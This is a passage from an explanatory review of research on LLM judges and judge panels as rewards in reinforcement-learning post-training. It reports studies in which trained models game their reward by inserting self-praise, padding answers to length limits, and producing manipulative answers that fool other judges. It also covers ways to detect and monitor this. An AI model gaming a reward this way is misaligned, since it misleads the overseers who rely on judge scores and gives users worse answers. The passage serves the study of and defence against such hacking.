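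The choice of rule made little difference. The lowest score, the variance penalty and covariance-based weights each selected 13 right answers, the plain average 12, and CARE 11. The judge that had looked best beforehand selected 9. The test was unusually hard for the judges because the small model solved only about 3% of problems per attempt. A small training pilot was inconclusive, and it compared two ways of choosing training prompts rather than different panels.

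Good outside evidence may also be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two additional reward models as independent checks on answers. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### Biased judges and incomplete rubrics

For tasks without a single right answer, developers now often give an LLM judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to that prompt. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a judge's score as

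$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}.$$

They define reward hacking as a bias term rising while true quality stays flat or falls. Neither the bias nor true quality is normally visible, so they planted a known bias. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against the rubric, and another added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The second copy only detects the planted feature, so this is not a panel in the usual sense.

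The trained model, Qwen3-4B, exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting as early as step 68 for blessing phrases and as late as step 478 for self-praise. Exploitation began sooner when good answers already tended to contain the rewarded feature early in training, so rewarding those answers also spread the feature. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics, the original model scored 42.8. It scored 47.4 after training without the planted bias and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

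If one judge in three gives a bonus of 1 for self-praise and the other two ignore it, the panel's average bonus is still 0.33. Wang and colleagues found that smaller bonuses, down to 0.3, delayed exploitation but did not change how fast it spread once it had begun. Averaging might therefore delay this kind of hacking without preventing it, unless some judge penalises self-praise.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that judges make without any planted bias. They trained models against one judge and used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 only to check the results. Before training, the weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria. Among the criteria that this judge newly marked as met during training, the share that all three panel members rejected rose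 from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The weaker judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answer never stated, or gave credit for text that was only on the right topic. A panel of these two judges might therefore share many weaknesses. Both come from OpenAI, however, so this doesn't show that judges from different families would share them.

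A shared rubric can mislead even a varied panel. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or avoiding faults. Adding judges from more families would not fix this, because they would all use the same rubric.

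An exploit can also carry over to judges that took no part in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b. Judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly more than those that did not, but the two kinds gave very different results when used as rewards. The scores from gpt-oss-120b soon fell for models trained against the non-reasoning judges and stayed high for models trained against the reasoning judges.

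The trained models earned high scores partly by learning to give manipulative answers that fooled gpt-oss-120b as well as the training judge. Such answers also fooled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where they helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. The training judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so a more varied panel might have been harder to fool.

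### Training with two judges

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, put mixed pairs of judges into the reward itself. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and science questions with GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same prompt, here eight. Each answer becomes more or less likely according to its advantage,

$$A = \frac{r - \bar r}{s},$$

where $r$ is its reward and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. The table shows scores on the English part of HealthBench.

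| Judges used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| Best of five single judges | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

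Liu, Harrington and colleagues found that averaging scores from Gemini and DeepSeek gave a worse result than using DeepSeek alone. The pair did better when training ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges differed by at least three points out of ten. The researchers set each such answer's reward to the group average, which makes its advantage zero, so training does not reinforce an answer that fools only one judge.

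For the other pair, they calculated each judge's expected rating from its output probabilities and weighted it by $1/(1+\text{variance})$, so a judge counts for less when its probability is spread across several ratings. This beat the best single judge only after they also dropped cases where the judges disagreed.

GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the best pair included the grader. Training with the grader is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because on a sample of 1,000 prompts, training with GPT-4o mini alone led to a lower score (0.296) than training with Gemini (0.310) or DeepSeek (0.317). On GPQA Diamond, which needs no LLM grader, the best pair scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference of less than one question on a test of about 99.

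The judges also favored long answers. In the same sample, only 4% of the original model's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. After training, the share was 16% with Gemini as the judge, 43% with GPT-4o mini, 76% with DeepSeek and 97% with gpt-oss-120b. Dropping the cases where two judges disagree cannot remove a preference they share. With GPT-4o mini, penalizing length directly worked better. It cut the share to 0.2% and slightly raised the score.

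No published training run from 2026 appears to compare one judge, a panel from a single model family and a mixed panel. *Judging the Judges* includes no pair of judges from the same family, so its gains could come from having two judges, from mixing developers or from dropping disputed answers. A fair test would use the same prompts, number of judge calls and aggregation rule for both panels, repeat each run with several seeds, and have people or a judge outside both panels grade the results.

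### Running judges during training

Judges grade each benchmark answer once, but during training they have new answers to grade at every step. Suppose a step has 1,024 answers, and each judge call uses 2,000 tokens of input and 200 of output. At the GPT-5.4 prices quoted earlier, one judge costs about \$8.20 per step, or \$9,800 for a run of 1,200 steps. Three judges at that price cost about \$29,500, while one GPT-5.4 nano judge costs about \$800. Comparing every pair of answers would cost more, since eight answers to a prompt form 28 pairs.

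Open-weight judges need their own hardware. For a typical run, Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 Nvidia A100 processors to train the model and another 32 to host one reasoning judge. Training for 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or six minutes per step.

A panel can also slow training, because the usual methods wait for every grade before updating the model. If each of three API judges is late on 5% of steps, independently of the others, at least one is late on 14% of steps. Developers could skip a late judge, but the reward would then depend partly on which judges had answered.

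If a provider updates an API model used as a judge during a training run, the reward changes too. In GRPO, adding the same amount to every answer's score for a prompt changes nothing, because the advantage subtracts the group average. But if one judge's scores become more spread out, that judge has more influence on a plain average of the panel's scores. A rule that discards answers when judges disagree is more sensitive to such changes, since a uniform three-point rise in one judge's ratings could make it discard answers the judges used to agree on. Using a fixed model version or open weights avoids most of this drift, and regrading the same answers at intervals would reveal any that remains.

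Developers can save money by training with one judge and using a panel only to monitor the run. Mahmoud and colleagues checked answers to 300 prompts every 25 steps. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead uses a single stronger judge from another model family every 20 steps and tracks how far the training judge's scores exceed the stronger judge's. Monitoring doesn't stop the model from exploiting the training judge, but it can show when to end the run.

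In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weaker judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training judge's own score did not show this decline. They also found a signal that needs no other judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the model without the rubric. In every run, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.
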